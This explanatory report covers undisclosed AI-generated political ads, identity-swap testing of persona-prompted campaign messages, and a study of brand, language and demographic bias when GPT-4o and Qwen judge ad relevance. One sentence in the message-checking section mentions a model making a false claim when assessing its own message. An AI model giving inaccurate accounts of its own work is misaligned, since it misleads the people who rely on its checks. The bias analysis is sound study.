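By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, backed by $137 million in spending. More than 70% had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Some ads used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a handshake, while others invented events. In one by Ken Paxton, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas,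 a fake version of his opponent writes in a Bible with a crayon.

Labels may have become less common as the number of ads grew. In May, 48% of the 33 ads identified by then had a disclaimer, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. But the researchers found ads by following news reports, looking for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). A search for disclaimers finds labeled ads more easily than unlabeled ones, so the true share without a label could be well above 70%.

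The federal government and many states don't require a label, so leaving one out isn't necessarily illegal. Where labels are required, enforcement is at an early stage. OPB (2026) reported that in July, Oregon was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a defeated candidate for Congress, had broken a two-year-old disclosure law with videos he posted on social media.

Labels can also be inconsistent. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a parody video that carried YouTube's notice of "altered or synthetic content", while Senator John Cornyn's fake video showing a rival as a "show dog" had no disclosure.

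None of these figures measures the use of persona prompts. A fake handshake can look wrong on screen, but viewers can't see that a model wrote a script for men over 65. The $187 million therefore shows how quickly campaigns adopted AI video, but almost nothing about how many use AI to tailor their wording.

### Checking messages before they run

Few rules cover the wording of messages, so whoever uses the model must do most of the checking. The obvious first check is an identity swap test. The childcare campaign can't run one by comparing its two messages, because their audiences differ in both age and gender. It needs messages for young women, young men, older women and older men, plus a generic set.

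With 100 messages in each set, the margin of error on a difference between two sets is up to about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect large differences. For example, a gap would be clear if 70 of the messages to older men included the subsidy's cost to taxpayers but only 30 of those to young women did.

This test checks the prompt, but voters will see only the one or two messages that the campaign picks. Someone should therefore also compare each chosen message with a generic one to see which facts it leaves out, which claims it adds, and whether anything about the group justifies the changes. The model's assessment of its own message isn't enough, as the false claim in CopyCop's leaked checklist showed.

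If the test finds a problem, the easiest fix is to change the instructions. The campaign could require the same facts in every version, or address parents of children under five instead of women aged 18 to 24. If it needs an author persona, it could try one of the prompt formats that produce fewer stereotypes. It has to repeat the test after any change, because a new instruction can remove one stereotype and introduce another.

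Changing the model's training costs more, and campaigns usually can't do it. A Microsoft study gives some idea of what retraining can achieve, although the task it tested was not writing.

### When a model judges the ad

Search engines can use language models to judge how well an ad matches what somebody typed. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether irrelevant details affect these judgments. The models label or score existing ads, so the results bear on which ads people see rather than on how models write ads for them.

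The researchers tested two models. GPT-4o labeled each match good, fair or bad, while a version of Qwen-7B that they had trained on 700,000 labeled examples estimated the probability that an ad is relevant. For confidentiality, they shifted most published figures by undisclosed amounts. The shifts preserve differences within each measure, so those differences are more informative than the figures themselves.

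Researchers first changed only the advertiser's name, using 2,000 retail ads and 878 job ads from real logs. GPT-4o labeled 14.6% of the retail ads bad when they carried the name of a large, well-known retailer ("Retailer A"), and 15.1% to 16.6% when they carried one of five other names. Of the job ads, 59.6% were labeled bad or fair when they carried the name of the better-known of two job sites, compared with 64.5% for the other. But Qwen gave one of the other retailers a higher average score than Retailer A.

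These differences are statistically significant for GPT-4o, but the tests compare ten runs on the same ads. They show that the gap isn't due to GPT-4o's randomness, and are weaker evidence that it would appear with other ads. Some of the preference may also be reasonable, since Retailer A sells almost everything and so probably stocks the product in question.

Translation had a larger effect. When GPT-4o labeled the same English ads and searches twice, its labels matched 94.6% of the time. Its labels for translated versions matched the English ones only 83.7% of the time for Chinese and 81.8% for Finnish. GPT-4o's labels were more favorable to the Chinese versions than to the Finnish ones, while Qwen's strongly favored the Finnish.

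For demographics, the researchers invented searches such as "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male" and paired them with real ads. The table shows some of the results, with GPT-4o's labels from ten runs and Qwen's single score.

| Group in the search | Ad | GPT-4o (good / fair / bad) | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | Engineering jobs | 0 / 3 / 7 | 0.270 |
| Males | Engineering jobs | 1 / 9 / 0 | 0.867 |
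| Females | Nursing jobs | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0.871 |
| Males | Nursing jobs | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0.246 |
| Females | Loans up to $100,000 | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0.930 |
| Males | Loans up to $100,000 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 0.893 |

GPT-4o and Qwen both linked engineering with men and nursing with women. For loans, GPT-4o favored men and Qwen slightly favored women. The GPT-4o cases are a selection of those with large differences, and Microsoft altered the counts, so we can't use them to tell how common such gaps are.

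The researchers also tested different wordings for the same group. Replacing "females" with "women" raised Qwen's score for engineering jobs from 0.270 to 0.369, a small change compared with the gap between the sexes. Wording mattered far more for age. The score was 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", though the two phrases describe largely the same people. A test with only one phrase per age group could have led to very different conclusions depending on the phrase.

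The results on race are harder to interpret. Qwen scored luxury housing lower for Black people than for White people (0.538 against 0.625) and low-cost housing higher (0.819 against 0.611). But GPT-4o labeled ads bad less often when the search mentioned Black people. It may have treated "jobs for Black people" as a search for employers that welcome them and "jobs for White people" as a request to discriminate. A search that mentioned no group would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the experiment didn't include one.

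### What the fixes achieved and cost

The researchers tried to correct only the preference for well-known advertisers. In one method, they hid the company's name from the model. In the other, they retrained Qwen after removing half of Retailer A's examples, either at random or only from those labeled good or fair.

| Fix | Effect on the preference | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names from GPT-4o | The model can't respond to a name it doesn't see | 62.3% to 64.1% when the search named no company; 58.8% to 59.9% when it did |
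| Hide names from Qwen | The same | 0.814 both times when the search named no company; 0.804 to 0.766 when it did |
| Remove Retailer A's examples at random | Its average lead over the other five went from 1.5 points to 1.4 | Not reported |
| Remove only its good and fair examples | Its average lead went from 1.5 points to zero | Not reported |

Qwen's accuracy is the probability that it scores a relevant ad above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 would be guessing. Hiding company names did not reduce its accuracy when the searcher had no company in mind, but noticeably reduced it when the searcher wanted a particular one. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the name only in the first case. GPT-4o's small gains come from a single run and amount to about 22 more correct labels out of 1,203 in one group and six out of 519 in the other.

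The retraining results show that the examples' labels mattered more than their number. When the researchers removed Retailer A's good and fair examples, its score hardly changed (59.6 to 59.7), but the other retailers' scores rose by an average of about 1.7 points and caught up. Without accuracy figures for the retrained model, it is unclear whether retraining made the model fairer or just less able to recognize when Retailer A's ads were the better match.

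The researchers left fixes for demographic and language bias to future work. Deleting "for women" from every search would make the results for men and women identical, but a woman searching for scholarships for women would then get ads for scholarships she may not be able to use. Hiding a company's name from someone looking for that company has the same drawback.
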